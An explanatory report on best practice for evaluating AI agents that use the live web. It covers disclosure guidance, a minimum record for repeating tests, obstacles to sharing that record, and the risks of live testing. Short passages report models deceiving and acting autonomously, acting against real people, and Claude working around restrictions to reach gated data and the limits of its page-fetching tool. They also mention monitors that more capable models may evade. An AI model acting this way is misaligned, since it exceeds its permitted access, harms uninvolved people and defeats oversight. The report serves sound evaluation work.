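UK AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the international network of government evaluators had completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document does not cover agents, but members discussed the open problems in testing them when they met in Seoul that month.

The most specific advice on disclosure is in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the network. ISED is Canada's innovation ministry. It wants evaluators to share enough for others to repeat the evaluation where feasible, including:

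- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- the model version, temperature and prompts;
- how the score is calculated, with the judge model's version and prompt;
- how far people checked the automatic verdicts;
- confidence intervals for almost every result;
- any relationship between the evaluator and the developer.

ISED says its advice is consistent with NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It also asks evaluators to disclose whether the correct answers vary with time or region, as with a question about the current prime minister of Canada. This is closely related to drift, but the list has no separate entry for the search provider, the pages a model read or the date of each run.

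ISED illustrates confidence intervals with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Overlap between intervals is only a rough guide, however. With 1,000 questions each and the same percentages, the intervals would be about 81% to 85% and 85% to 89%. These overlap slightly before rounding, but the difference between the models would be 4 ± 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell them apart.

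Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report tests. It sums up the purpose of a safety evaluation as a question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" On the live web, testers can answer that question only if they saved the input. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

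*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, covers containment for higher-risk cybersecurity tests. It recommends threat modelling, limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. The recommended controls can change what an agent manages to do, so testers who want a repeatable score need to record them.

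All of this advice leaves a lot to evaluators' discretion. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI is working with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements.

### A minimum record for repeating a test

The existing guidance and the sources of drift suggest a minimum record for a live-web test.

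| Record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, sampling settings and active safeguards | The same model can behave differently with its filters off |
| Scaffold version, full prompt, tools and limits | A step limit or a stated boundary can change the failure rate |
| Time and location of every run | Search results depend on both |
| Search provider, settings, queries and ranked results | A new search may return different sources |
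| Every retrieved page, as the model received it | The model's next action depends on the exact text |
| Pages in the results that the model did not open | Another model may choose them |
| Log of actual network connections | The environment may differ from its description |
| Full transcripts, including all actions | Others can check for conduct that the first judge missed |
| Judge and monitor versions, instructions and verdicts | Either can change the number of failures |
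| Runs started, finished, crashed, stopped and repeated, and items removed | Each choice changes the total from which testers calculate the rate |
| Runs that reached an offending page | A model may fail less only because it saw fewer such pages |
| Failure rates with error margins and the method used | Readers can tell whether a difference exceeds chance |

For an agent that clicks through websites, another team also needs recordings in WARC files or working copies of the sites.

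The network log is easy to overlook. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setting gave it to them. Anyone who later followed the written description exactly would have run a different test. A log would have revealed the error. It would also help testers check a model's claim to have reached a real website.

Old transcripts can be useful in ways nobody expected when the test ran. After OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found its three incidents, which it could not have done from the scores alone.

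Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose each run makes 20 searches that return ten results each, and a saved page takes 2 megabytes. Saving every result would take 400 megabytes per run, or 160 gigabytes for the 400-item test, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

### Obstacles to sharing the record

Copyright law may prevent a team from sharing stored web pages even if the team is allowed to keep them for its own research. Where the law allows, the team could instead host the pages on its own test server and let outsiders run models there. Outsiders could then repeat the test without receiving a copy, though they would depend on the team to keep the server running.

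Privacy is a bigger problem for agents than for models that only read, because an agent's transcript may include messages to real people, account names or personal data from a page. Testers can replace names before they publish a transcript, but a model rerun on the edited text receives a slightly different input. They should use the same substitute each time a name appears, and privately rerun a few tests on the unedited text to see whether the changes matter. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

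Some test data is itself dangerous. ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked such data, provide general information about it and perhaps include harmless invented examples. It suggests three levels of access. The public would receive a description that reveals nothing useful to attackers, trusted bodies would receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers would receive the full findings on weaknesses in their own models.

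ISED also advises evaluators to keep some test items private so that developers can't train on them. It considers independent evaluators well suited to hold these items, but doesn't say how many there should be. The holders could share them with one other trusted evaluator, who would check the result independently without making the items public.

Models may also become unavailable, because a provider can withdraw an old version and some versions were never public. UK AISI tested models with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, a configuration that ordinary customers can't buy. An outside laboratory could use the published prompt and a model of the same name and still test a different system. Developers could solve this by keeping old versions available to approved evaluators for a stated period.

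Approved access is still rare and depends on the developer. Outside evaluators usually have limited access to the model, little technical information and little time. In October, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessment results, but Anthropic can't make all the underlying information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR may therefore be able to check a result that nobody without that access can repeat.

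Governments can restrict access too. The US administration asked developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An evaluator that loses access after testing one model can't test the next under the same conditions, however good its records are.

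### The dispute over live tests

UK AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Without access, an agent might fail only because it couldn't download a tool, and the test would understate what the model can do. OpenAI also describes tests with internet access as closer to a real attack. Outside cybersecurity, a live test can include current scams, advertisements and site changes that no stored collection contains.

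Live tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. UK AISI says it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Once researchers knew what to look for, however, they reproduced similar conduct with simulated tools. This suggests that live access was more useful for discovering the problem than for measuring it.

The main argument against live access is that it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and avoiding it depended on human vigilance. More precise estimates also require more runs, which lead to more incidents. If a model acts against real people in 21% of runs, 100 live runs will produce about 21 incidents. If the rate is 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 runs to expect three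 failures, each of which may affect someone.

A monitor can reduce the danger by blocking an action before it takes effect, so testers can count the attempt as a failure without letting it reach anyone. But if the monitor misses 5% of attempts, about one of those 21 will still get through. Testers would have to measure the miss rate in a closed environment before deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A more capable model might also evade the monitor more often.

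Restricting an agent to reading is safer but doesn't remove every risk, because requesting a page can be unauthorised even if the agent never fills in a form. Anthropic's October cases included Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and getting past the limits of its page-fetching tool.

For many tests, a fresh snapshot is a better compromise. Ordinary software could collect search results and pages in the morning, and the model could search that copy in the afternoon without contacting any website. Testers would learn how the model handles current false claims, and other teams could repeat the test on the same pages. The copy would have the usual gaps. For tasks that involve submitting forms, testers would still need a simulated site or, in exceptional cases, a closely monitored live test.

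Live testing is easier to justify for released products, which already use the live web with their normal safeguards on. The 2026 restrictions do not stop NewsGuard or the broadcasters from questioning public chatbots. Such audits add little risk for other people and measure what users encounter. If developers keep testing offline before release, much of the public evidence about live failure rates may come from outsiders after release. To compare those rates with the developers' earlier figures, testers would also need to run the released model on the stored pages.
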